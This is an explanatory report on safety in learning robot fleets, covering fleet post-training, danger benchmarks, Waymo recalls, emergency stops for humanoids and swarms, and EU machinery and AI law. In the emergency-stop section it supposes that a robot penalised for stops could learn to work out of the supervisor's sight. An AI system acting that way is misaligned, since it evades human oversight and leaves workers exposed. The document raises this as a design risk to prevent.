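AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, shortened the cycle with *SOP*, its system for scalable online post-training. Ten two-armed robots shared one controller. Four restocked grocery shelves, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes. In the main version, an operator took over when a robot was about to fail, and the controller learned to imitate the correction. Using Recap as the learning method worked less well, especially for restocking.

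After three hours of learning, the robots succeeded in 94% to 98% of attempts, depending on the task. They typically completed about twice as many attempts per hour as before, not counting the time people spent resetting the scene. In a separate restocking experiment, four robots that pooled their experience reached 80% success in 72 minutes, compared with 174 minutes for one robot.

The server published a new version of the controller after every 25 training steps. *SOP* describes no test between training and release, and no procedure for rolling the controller back. An operator could presumably publish an old version again, but the server would replace it after another 25 steps unless the operator also paused training. The operators who took over from failing robots were therefore the main check on each new version, and they saw it only once it was controlling a robot.

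Wang and colleagues built on this system with 16 robots and eight tasks, including making tea and cocktails. Their controller learned mainly from a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else, and succeeded in 95% of attempts on average.

The largest of these experiments, *Learning from Fleet Experience*, uses no expert corrections after the initial training. When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of the record from shortly before the end of the attempt. It finds similar moments, typically the ten closest matches, in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet, and trains the controller more heavily on what those robots did next. It never trains the controller to imitate failed attempts. With 96 robots, this raised the success rate for packaging phones from 79.2% to 98.3%.

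If an operator marks an attempt as a success even though the robot scraped the table, other robots may learn the scraping movement too.

The researchers tested the final controllers on two robots that had not contributed training data. They ran 120 attempts per task, and success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%. A similar test would be useful before any release because it shows whether an update works on robots whose data was not used to train it. But as the warehouse example shows, 120 attempts are too few to find rare faults.

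Fleets of this size also need constant upkeep. During the 96-robot run, a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average across the fleet, or about once every 35 hours per robot. The software restarted the failed part while the other robots carried on, so faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time. Robots may also run different versions at the same time. After an accident, investigators would need to know which version the robot involved was running, and a rollback would have to reach robots on several versions.

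### Documented results and company announcements

Companies have announced larger or more ambitious systems than these papers document. At a conference in July 2026, AgiBot executive Yao Maoqing reported learning across 100 robots and a success rate of 99.99% on an electronics production line, according to 董 in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*, a Chinese news article. That is one failure in 10,000 attempts, compared with about one in 50 for the best task in *SOP*. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know how many attempts the company counted, what it treated as a failure and whether people stepped in.

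Companies are also starting to offer model updates as a service. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced in October that customers can upload their own data, adapt the company's models and run them on its servers. The company says it can update the underlying models rapidly. If a customer has tested a robot with one version, replacing the model could invalidate the test even if nobody touches the robot. The customer would need advance notice of each change and a way to stay on the old version while testing the new one.

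Home humanoids are at an earlier stage. The US company Figure says its robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The tasks included tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. The trials measured how well a trained model coped with new homes, not whether it improved by working in them. The success rate also doesn't show how the maker tests updates, whether it sends them to a few robots first, or how quickly it can withdraw a bad one.

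### Testing a robot's judgement of danger

A fleet's developer could test how well each version judges danger before releasing it. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks do this with questions about physical safety. The first benchmark, introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), used text and images, with some scenarios based on real injury reports. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports the share of answers that agree with human judgements of what is safe. The researchers also had models write and amend robot constitutions, building on AutoRT's hand-written rules.

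ASIMOV-2.0 followed later in 2025 and has three parts:

- **Injury:** Does the model recognize a risk and how serious it is?
- **Constraints:** Does the model respect the limits of a particular robot, such as how much force it may use?
- **Video:** Does the model notice danger as it develops in a video?

According to *ARC*, every major model tested had a constraint violation rate of at least 30%. The test covered GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models. *ARC* also reports that Google added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

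*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) acknowledges that good answers are not enough. It reports that models perform differently on text than on other kinds of input, and presents its benchmark as a step towards the reliability that industrial standards require of safety functions.

A model's correct answers to questions about danger don't show how a robot will move. For example, a model might correctly answer that a robot arm must stop if a child reaches towards it. If the arm is moving at 1 m/s, the software takes 0.3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the arm at 5 m/s², the arm travels 0.3 m before braking and another 0.1 m while stopping. It would hit a hand 0.35 m away. A written question doesn't test the reaction time, the brakes or the force of the contact. A video question can test whether the model notices the hand in time, but not whether the arm stops.

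Such a test may also miss the effects of an update entirely. *SOP* kept the language part of the model frozen during training and updated the parts that process images and produce movements. If the language part alone answered a set of text questions, its answers would stay the same after every update, even if the robot had started to move dangerously. This follows from the design, and AgiBot did not run such a test.

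*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) therefore treats the model's judgement as one of several safety layers. The model assesses safety before acting, while separate low-level systems handle hazards such as collisions. A release test would need to cover those systems too, by running the new controller on a real robot.

### A fault in every car

Driverless cars show how well a company can find and repair a fault that a whole fleet shares. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had not stayed stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. (A recall of this kind usually means a software update, not a trip to a garage.)

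Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes, or about one for every 400 cars. Most cars therefore never showed the fault, although they ran the same software, and a test of a few cars would almost certainly have missed it. With central records, operators can connect such rare events across a fleet.

Days before the recalls, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The department said three cars had driven into construction zones on separate occasions, and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo said the closed-lane fault had caused no reported collisions or injuries.

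The Machine Record cites a report that Waymo had already sent out an update for the police-signal fault. The company was still working on the closed-lane fault, and kept its cars off freeways in the meantime. Waymo could contain the fault this way because it could restrict every car's routes without first understanding how to correct its driving.

A rollback might not have helped, because earlier software had a similar fault. In June, Waymo had recalled more than 3,800 cars that might enter closed freeway construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Every recalled car had the fault, and incidents had occurred in San Francisco and Phoenix (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*). Five months later, cars were still entering closed lanes. A central update can reach every car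 quickly, but engineers still have to find a repair that works.

There is no sign that learning after deployment contributed to these faults. The case is evidence about detecting and repairing errors in shared software, whether people wrote the faulty behaviour, trained it in advance or let the fleet learn it. Continuous learning would have made the investigation harder, because the software might have changed several times between the first and eleventh incidents.

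### Central updates or local adaptation

Supporters of central updates cite pooled experience and easier oversight. In *SOP*, four robots learned restocking more than twice as fast as one, and a developer can test one controller far more thoroughly than 1,000 different ones. Engineers can also spot rare faults when many robots report to one place. If each of Waymo's cars had learned its own way of driving, 11 incidents might each have had a different cause, and engineers would have had to correct each car separately.

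One argument for local adaptation is that robots and their workplaces differ. A robot with a worn motor needs a correction that would make other robots perform worse, and a central server may be slow to detect the problem or never collect enough examples of it. Local learning also continues when the connection fails, and it can keep video of people's homes inside those homes. Most importantly, a learning mistake normally affects only one robot.

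The risk from updates depends on both how often an update is dangerous and how many robots receive it. Suppose 1,000 robots each make their own update, and each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. On average, one robot becomes dangerous in every round of updates. If the robots share a single update with the same chance of being dangerous, the average is still one robot per round, but all 1,000 become dangerous together, about once in 1,000 rounds. Central updates are easier to test, release in stages and roll back, but they are safer on average only if developers use these advantages to make a dangerous update less likely or stop it from spreading. Sending each new version to every robot without a test risks the larger accident and gives up the main reason for central control.

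Developers can also combine the two approaches by sending every robot the same tested controller and letting each one learn only a small correction within fixed limits. ToddlerBot's researchers did something similar when they let learning adjust only a short list of numbers. Engineers could test the controller at the extremes of the permitted corrections before release, and a robot could return to the shared version by setting its correction to zero. The limits would have to be narrow enough to test but wide enough to compensate for a worn motor. A robot that needed a larger correction would have to stop and wait for a repair.

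## Emergency stops for walking robots and swarms

Staff can usually stop a robot arm bolted to the floor by cutting its power, but a humanoid needs power to stay upright, and some robots in a swarm may never receive the command to stop. Learning adds a further difficulty if the controller that carries out the stop also keeps changing.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* explains them. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

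| Category | What happens to the motors' power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off immediately | A conveyor belt coasts to a halt |
| 1 | It stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | A robot arm brakes, then loses power |
| 2 | It stays on during and after the stop | A robot arm brakes, then holds its load in the air |

A second standard, ISO 13850, covers emergency stops. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, the standard requires a red button on a yellow background where practicable, protection against accidental presses, and a stop category suited to the machine's risks. The machine must not restart automatically, so someone has to reset it first.

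Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* describes the emergency stop as a backup, not a primary means of reducing risk. The stop works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button. If that takes one second, a robot walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.4 m before it begins to stop.

### What happens when a humanoid loses power

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine safety standards assume a machine is safe once its power is off, but a walking humanoid falls over when it loses power.

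A simple model gives an idea of the speed. Treat a 1.7 m humanoid as a uniform rod of length L and mass m that tips over from upright about its feet. Its centre of mass drops by L/2, which releases energy mgL/2. A rod turning about one end at angular speed ω has energy mL²ω²/6, so:

mgL/2 = mL²ω²/6, which gives ω² = 3g/L

The top of the rod moves at ωL, so it lands at:

v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7.1 m/s

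This is about 25 km/h, faster than an object dropped from the same height would land (5.8 m/s). The top is already moving at 4.5 m/s when it is 1 m above the floor, about the height of a small child.

The model treats the humanoid as a uniform, rigid rod and ignores any walking speed it had before it fell. A real robot's knees and hips may fold when the motors lose power, which would usually slow the impact. Its feet may also slip, and its joints have friction. The result is therefore a rough estimate for a stiff fall, not a prediction for a particular robot.

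The fall can also create new hazards. In August 2026, a humanoid training for a competition in China hit a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks, as Landymore (2026) reports in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*.

### Stopping without falling

*Built for the Real World*, by the US company Agility Robotics, says that the third generation of its humanoid robot, Digit, at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but Digit could fall if it lost contact with the controller. Later robots have an onboard safety controller, separate from the main control system, and use a Category 1 stop. In this stop, the motors keep their power until Digit can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

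Even with these changes, Agility kept its deployed robots behind barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the company designed Digit 5, announced in September 2026, to work without barriers by stopping or sitting down when people are near. Sitting should also make a later loss of power less dangerous, because the robot has a shorter distance to fall.

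Ding and colleagues at Siemens tested a controlled stop on a Unitree G1 humanoid in a 3 by 1.5 m work cell. A light curtain, which detects anyone who crosses its beams, guarded the open side. The curtain and an emergency button connected to a safety controller outside the robot. The researchers interrupted communication in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the G1 came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes are encouraging but statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as about 22%.

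Engineers can calculate a failure rate for a conventional emergency stop that cuts the power. In a Siemens example, the whole system has about seven dangerous failures per billion hours. Ding and colleagues could not calculate a rate for the G1 humanoid's emergency stop because its last step depends on the robot's own balancing software, whose failure rate nobody has established.

A slow stop also requires more space. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response time at about 1.1 seconds. The standard they use for placing light curtains assumes that people walk at 1.6 m/s, so a person could cover 1.76 m in that time. The curtain would have to be at least that far from the hazard, with extra distance to allow for someone reaching through the beams and for any movement of the robot towards the person. The robot can't always brake harder, because an abrupt stop may topple it, and if it has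 one foot in the air, it generally has to finish the step.

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict, from the robot's current position and movement, whether a fixed stopping controller would succeed. The network can start the stop early if success becomes too unlikely. In tests on a real G1 humanoid, it recognized 94.1% of the states from which stopping would be unsafe, but it also raised a false alarm in 30% of the safe ones. The risk was highest when the robot was picking up or placing an object, because its upper body could hit something during the stop.

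Sun and colleagues argue that detecting over 99% of unsafe states meets the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial reliability grade. Their network reached that figure only in simulation, at a setting that misclassified 38% of safe states. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the network, write that such a monitor can reduce risk but cannot by itself provide the evidence needed for certification. This position is more convincing, because a detection rate does not show how often the sensors, computer or stopping controller will fail.

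Sometimes a controlled fall is safer than trying to stay upright. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes software that chooses between the two. Its stopping controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 simulated starting states and failed from about 6,500.

### What the robot standards cover

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* says that the 2011 version required just a few safety functions, while the 2025 revision requires more than 20. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists the default reliability of several, on a scale from performance level (PL) a to e, where e is the most reliable:

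| Function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous functions | PL c |
| Protective stop | Stops the hazards that a protective device, such as a light curtain, controls | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Limits speed to 250 mm/s or less | PL d |

Designers can choose a different level if a more detailed risk assessment supports it. The revision also adds cybersecurity requirements and a separate function for ordinary stops, partly so that staff do not use the emergency stop at the end of a shift.

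ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around and has to balance. A new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), is meant to fill this gap. According to ISO, it will cover robots with legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It will apply only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access. A planned second part will cover integrating these robots into particular applications.

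By mid-2026, ISO 25785-1 was still a committee draft. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that China is also planning mandatory national standards for humanoids, including for electrical and mechanical safety, and announced a public consultation on the plans in December 2026.

### A kick at a public demonstration

In June 2026, news outlets reported that a humanoid robot had kicked a small child in the stomach at a public demonstration in China. *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy* (Herda, 2026) identifies the robot as a Unitree G1. According to *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026), it was performing a martial-arts routine and the kick was accidental.

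Prada (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". If so, the immediate problem was that a child could get within reach of a kicking robot. A barrier would have addressed that, while an emergency stop would have helped only if someone had pressed it before the kick landed. The engineers' account does not suggest that learning had changed the robot's behaviour. ISO 25785-1 would not have applied even if it had been in force, because the demonstration was open to the public.

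### Stopping 100 robots at once

If an operator sends a stop message to 100 robots, and each has an independent 1% chance of missing it, the chance that all of them receive it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the operator sends three messages, a robot keeps moving only if it misses all three.

| Messages sent | Chance that a given robot misses them all | Chance that all 100 stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 37% |
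| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% |

Real networks can be much worse. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026), robots received only about 60% of the messages they should have from each other. At that rate, an operator would need to send about 15 independent messages to reach 99.99%.

Repeated messages are rarely independent, because whatever blocks the first one may still be there for the next. A robot behind a steel shelf may miss all three. In the extreme case where every robot that misses the first message also misses the others, the chance of stopping the whole swarm stays at 37%. Site-wide radio interference could block every message to every robot.

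A second radio channel helps if the same interference does not affect both. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a drone swarm with a separate emergency channel that makes every drone land and then disarm.

A more reliable approach is to send a regular signal, often called a *heartbeat*, that permits the robots to keep moving. Each robot has a timer that triggers a stop if the signal does not arrive. If interference blocks the signal, the robots stop, perhaps unnecessarily, rather than keep moving when they should stop.

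The timer has to allow for a few lost signals. Suppose the heartbeat arrives ten times a second and each robot independently misses 1% of the signals:

| Robot stops after | Unnecessary stops across 100 robots | Delay after the heartbeat ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 missed signal | About 10 per second | About 0.1 seconds |
| 3 in a row | About one every 17 minutes | About 0.3 seconds |
| 5 in a row | About one every four months | About 0.5 seconds |

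If robots relay the heartbeat to each other, each signal needs a number or timestamp. Otherwise, old copies could keep circulating after the operator stops sending new ones.

Robots that stop this way should wait for a person to reset them, unlike the mEDEA e-pucks, which restarted automatically.

The right response to a lost heartbeat also depends on the robot. A small wheeled robot can cut power to its motors, but first a drone has to land and a humanoid has to reach a stable position.

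### Stopping motion, stopping learning and restoring a controller

Suppose a humanoid in a warehouse has learned to swing its arm out when it turns, and nearly hits a worker. Staff can respond in three ways, each of which leaves part of the problem in place:

| Action | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stop motion | The robot stands still | The faulty controller stays in memory, and a server may continue training it |
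| Stop learning, for example with a freeze switch | The controller stops changing | The robot still swings its arm when it turns |
| Restore an earlier controller, as in a fleet rollback | The robot goes back to its old way of turning | Further learning may produce the same fault again |

After a near miss, staff would probably need to stop the robot first and then pause learning, including any training on a server. Next, they would save a copy of the faulty controller for investigators and load a version that had passed its tests. Changing controllers in mid-stride could cause a fall, so the switch should wait until the robot is stable. Before learning resumes, engineers would also have to correct the reward or training data that produced the fault.

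Emergency stops can affect what a robot learns. If the training program counts every stop as a failed attempt, the robot may learn to avoid whatever makes people press the button. It could learn to keep its arm close to its body, but it could also learn to work where the supervisor can't see it.

The stop circuit should not depend on the learning controller, because that controller may be the source of the fault. An update could damage the stopping behaviour without anyone noticing until an emergency. Agility's separate safety controller is meant to step in when the main system has a bug or makes a bad decision. The stop in Ding and colleagues' work cell was less independent, because external equipment could send the command but the G1's own balancing software had to carry it out. If that software had been learning, each update could have changed how well the robot stopped.

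A safer design for a learning humanoid would have a fixed stopping controller on a separate processor, which could take control of the motors and which learning could not alter. Engineers would still have to check the controller after updates, because whether it works depends on what the robot is doing when it takes over. For instance, if learning raises the walking speed from 1 to 1.4 m/s, the robot needs about twice the distance to stop at the same rate of braking. A fixed speed limit would reduce the need for new tests by keeping the robot at speeds engineers have already checked, but an update could still introduce a posture or arm movement from which the robot cannot stop safely.

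## European law on machines with self-evolving behaviour

From 20 January 2027, companies that sell learning robots in the European Union will have to follow specific rules on how those robots may change. The rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. Two later laws amended the regulation without changing the January date. One added procedures for supply emergencies in 2024, and the other changed the regulation's relationship with the EU's AI Act in 2026.

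Robots sold before that date can stay on the market under the old directive, even if they go on learning for years.

The regulation exempts machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, an exemption that would probably have covered Khepera and the Brandeis robots. It also largely exempts motor vehicles such as Waymo's. A company that builds a robot for its own use counts as its manufacturer. At trade fairs and demonstrations, exhibitors may show a robot that does not comply if a sign makes this clear, but they must protect the people present.

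### Which learning systems need an outside assessment

Manufacturers of most machines assess their own designs and declare that they comply. For some riskier categories, a *notified body* must take part. This is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out such assessments. Two of these categories concern learning:

- safety components, sold separately, that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning and ensure a safety function
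- machinery with a built-in system of the same kind that nobody has sold separately

A *safety function* eliminates or reduces a risk, for example by stopping a robot when a person comes near. A robot's learning requires a notified body if the robot learns to recognise people and relies on that to stop, but not if it only learns faster routes between shelves and relies on a fixed scanner to stop.

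The European Union justifies the outside assessment in the regulation's recitals, the explanations that precede its articles. It notes that such systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to other systems, all of which can make harm more likely and more severe.

*Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, 2026) advises notified bodies to assess only the built-in learning system, not the whole machine. But a robot's ability to stop in time also depends on its speed, brakes and load. The manufacturer remains responsible for assessing those and for checking that they still match what the learning system does.

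### What the control system must do

Annex III of the European Union's regulation requires the manufacturer of every machine to set the limits of the machine's safety functions as part of the risk assessment. The control system must prevent any change to settings or rules that could create a hazard, whether by an operator or through the machine's own learning. A robot may therefore learn as long as its learning doesn't weaken its safety limits. A fixed routine or safety filter is one way to meet this requirement.

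Further requirements apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with varying levels of autonomy, even if the learning is unrelated to a safety function.

First, the control system must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space". If a manufacturer defines the space as aisles 1 to 10 of a warehouse, a fixed program can compare the robot's position with a map and stop it from entering aisle 11. It is harder to check whether the robot is keeping to its task. A robot may learn to swing its arm out while carrying boxes, and the regulation gives no test for deciding whether the new movement is part of the task.

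Second, it must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it stays safe. The regulation does not define correction, which could mean stopping the robot, freezing its learning or restoring an earlier controller. As the emergency-stop example showed, each leaves a different part of the problem unsolved. A robot that can be corrected only through a remote server would probably not comply, because nobody could correct it while the connection was down.

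Third, the machine must be able to record data about safety-related decisions. This is one of several record-keeping duties:

| Record | Which machines | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Data on interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | All | Five years after the upload |
| Safety-related decisions made by software-based safety systems | Those with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection |
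| Evidence of changes to the software or its configuration | All | No period stated |
| Technical documentation | All | At least 10 years after sale |

If a robot injures a worker in March 2028 and a national authority asks for the records in June 2029, the manufacturer must still have the version log but may already have deleted the data on the decisions that led to the injury. The first two records are kept only to show an authority that the machine complies, and the regulation gives the injured worker no right to see them. The data recorder that Winfield and Jirotka proposed, by contrast, is primarily for investigating accidents.

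The five-year log also omits changes a robot makes to its safety software by retraining itself, because the log covers only versions that someone uploads. The separate duty to collect evidence of software changes may cover on-board learning, but it is unclear whether a changed connection strength in a neural network counts as a software change.

Before selling the machine, the manufacturer must also assess hazards that could arise from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. If one of the regulation's objectives is not achievable with current technology, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

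### Whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving

Many manufacturers train a neural network before sale and then freeze it. The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, and people disagree about whether these networks have it.

Intertek (2025) argues that trained models have self-evolving behaviour even if nothing changes after sale. It describes a trained model's behaviour as "a form of evolution that occurred during the training phase" and that appears during operation. On this reading, most machine-learning components that ensure safety would need assessment by a notified body. Intertek would benefit commercially from this, since it sells testing services.

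The narrower reading relies on the recitals, which exclude software "incapable of learning or evolving" from these outside assessments. On this reading, a frozen network is excluded because it cannot learn. Annex III also refers to a machine's learning phase and to hazards from its later evolution, which makes little sense if all the evolution took place before sale.

However, the same recital describes the excluded software as programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. Nobody programs a neural network's individual responses, so a frozen network may not fit the exclusion either. A frozen network also depends on data and is opaque, which are two of the reasons for requiring outside assessment.

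The narrower reading fits the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" better, but Intertek's reading better fits the reasons for the rule. A frozen detector that fails to recognise a crouching worker is as dangerous on the day of sale as a learning detector with the same fault. Freezing only removes the risk that further learning will make the detector worse.

The European Commission has not settled the question. It is preparing a guide to the regulation, and its expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026. None covers AI safety functions, because the group drafting the guide had not fully agreed on that chapter, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. One of the four explains the five-year software log. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding, according to the draft minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert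 Group on Machinery* (2026), so a court could reach a different conclusion.

Standards bodies have not settled which machines need a notified body either. The European standards organisation CEN (2022) adopted a technical report on machine learning in machinery, CEN ISO/TR 22100-5, but it leaves out AI in safety-related sensors and control systems, which are the systems at issue here. A draft revision of EN ISO 12100, the main standard on assessing machinery risks, addresses unintended self-developing behaviour, according to IBF Solutions. That may help manufacturers assess a learning machine, but it does not decide whether the machine needs a notified body.

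### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for *high-risk* AI systems. AI in a product is high-risk if it is either a safety component or the product itself, and the law requires a third party to assess that product. The dispute over frozen models therefore affects how the AI Act applies, because a frozen detector that does not need a notified body under machinery law may also fall outside the Act's high-risk requirements.

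Two of the Act's provisions cover systems that keep learning after sale. Article 15 deals with *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose a robot's person detector often misses crouching workers, and the robot uses the detector to label its own camera images for training. It will label some images of crouching workers as "no person", and retraining on those images will make the detector miss crouching workers even more often. Developers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, for example by having people label a sample of the images.

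Under Article 43, a high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn, *predetermined changes* do not count as substantial modifications. These are changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It left both provisions unchanged but delayed the high-risk requirements, partly because the necessary standards were late.

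| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Unchanged |
| AI Act requirements for high-risk uses that the Act lists itself, such as some uses in employment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also means that most of the AI Act does not apply directly to machinery. Previously, a manufacturer of machinery with high-risk AI would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Now the Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 15, and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

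The rule on feedback loops should therefore apply to machinery by August 2028. Article 43 is not among the provisions the Commission must reflect, so the AI Act's rule on predetermined changes, as written, may never apply to robots. But machinery law has its own rule on planned changes.

### Changes planned in advance

Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a *substantial modification* to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have it assessed again. (People who modify their own machines for non-professional use are exempt.) A change counts as substantial only if it meets all three of these conditions:

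1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It makes certain new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose a customer trains a robot to stack boxes three metres high, which its manufacturer never planned for. If the robot can now tip over and needs a wider base, the modification is substantial and the customer takes on the manufacturer's duties. If the customer instead trains it to drive faster, and a lower software speed limit is enough to address the added risk, the third condition is probably not met. Companies that let customers adapt a robot's controller with their own data would need to state which changes they have planned for.

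A change that the manufacturer planned is never a substantial modification, however large. The manufacturer must consider it in the risk assessment, but the regulation does not explicitly require a list of permitted changes and the test each one must pass.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does ask for such a list when the maker of an AI-enabled medical device wants approval for future changes. The maker submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the planned changes, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Changes that follow the authorised plan do not need a new submission, but others may. A plan can cover automatic changes and changes that differ from one device to another. The FDA does not review warehouse robots, but the same method could work for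 them.

For example, a plan for a robot's person detector might allow monthly retraining on images from customers' warehouses. Each new version would have to recognise people in at least 9,990 of 10,000 test images, and detect crouching people at least as well as the previous version. If it failed either test, the robots would keep the previous version. The plan would not cover a change that let the robot work outdoors.

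With a plan like this, a reviewer approves the pass mark before anyone knows the results, so the company cannot lower it to let a disappointing update through. However, if engineers reuse the same 10,000 images every month, they may choose versions that do well on those images but not in new warehouses. The plan would need to require fresh test images from time to time.

Like the FDA's approach, Article 43 of the AI Act requires the provider to determine and document changes at the first assessment. The machinery rule requires less detail, so a manufacturer could plan "monthly improvements" without committing to a particular test.

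### One warehouse robot in three versions

Suppose a manufacturer sells a wheeled robot after January 2027 to carry boxes in a European warehouse where people also work. One neural network sets the robot's route and speed. A second, which the manufacturer built itself, detects people and signals the robot to stop. The route network has no safety function, and a fixed program keeps the robot within the mapped aisles.

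In the first version, both networks are frozen. In the second, engineers retrain them each month on data from the whole fleet and send out an update, using the cycle described for robot fleets. In the third, both networks learn on the robot itself.

| | Frozen | Monthly fleet updates | On-board learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is its behaviour self-evolving? | Disputed | Arguably, although the robot does not change itself | Yes |
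| Does the person detector need a notified body? | Only if frozen models count | If the updates count as self-evolving, or frozen models count | Yes |
| Does the route network need one? | No | No | No |
| What goes in the five-year log? | Any safety software uploaded later | Every uploaded version of the detector, about 60 in five years | Uploaded versions, but perhaps not on-board changes |
| Must it record safety decisions for a year? | Only if frozen models count | If its behaviour counts as self-evolving | Yes |

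#### The frozen version

If frozen models do not count as self-evolving, the company can assess the whole robot itself. The same frozen detector could face different checks if the company had bought it from a supplier, because devices that detect people are a separate category when sold as safety components. Their manufacturer can avoid a notified body only by fully applying harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. *Harmonised standards* are European standards that the Commission has formally recognised as a way to show compliance. Participants in the European Commission's April meeting were concerned that existing standards cover the AI requirements only partly.

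#### The version with monthly updates

The law is least clear when the learning happens on a server that sends updates to the robots. The robots and server could together be seen as a system that evolves through machine learning, or each update could be seen as a new frozen model that engineers chose to release. If the second view prevailed and frozen models did not count as self-evolving, a company could avoid an outside assessment by moving the learning from the robot to a server. That would be odd, since a bad update from a server can reach the whole fleet.

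The monthly updates are not substantial modifications, because the company planned them. But if a notified body has approved the detector's design, the company must tell that body about changes that could affect compliance and get additional approval for them, which could mean 12 approvals a year. Another procedure, in which the notified body approves the company's quality system, may suit frequent updates better because it focuses on how the company designs and tests its products. The regulation has no explicit equivalent of the FDA's plan.

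#### The version that learns on board

This robot clearly has self-evolving behaviour, but it is difficult to assess because the detector a notified body tests before sale might be different after a day of use. The notified body would need evidence about every state that learning could produce, or about a fixed check that blocks dangerous changes. The regulation requires the control system to prevent dangerous changes but does not explain how a manufacturer can show that it always will.

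The company could make this much easier by freezing the detector and letting only the route network learn. The learning would then not need a notified body, although the requirements on task and movement space and on correction would still apply. The dispute over frozen models would still apply to the detector. The route network could also learn to take corners too fast for the detector to react in time, but a fixed speed limit would reduce that risk.

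### Objections to the rules

Germany, Siemens and the chip-equipment maker ASML lobbied against making manufacturers follow two laws for the same machine, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026). The Omnibus largely gave them what they wanted. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that, in principle, a manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

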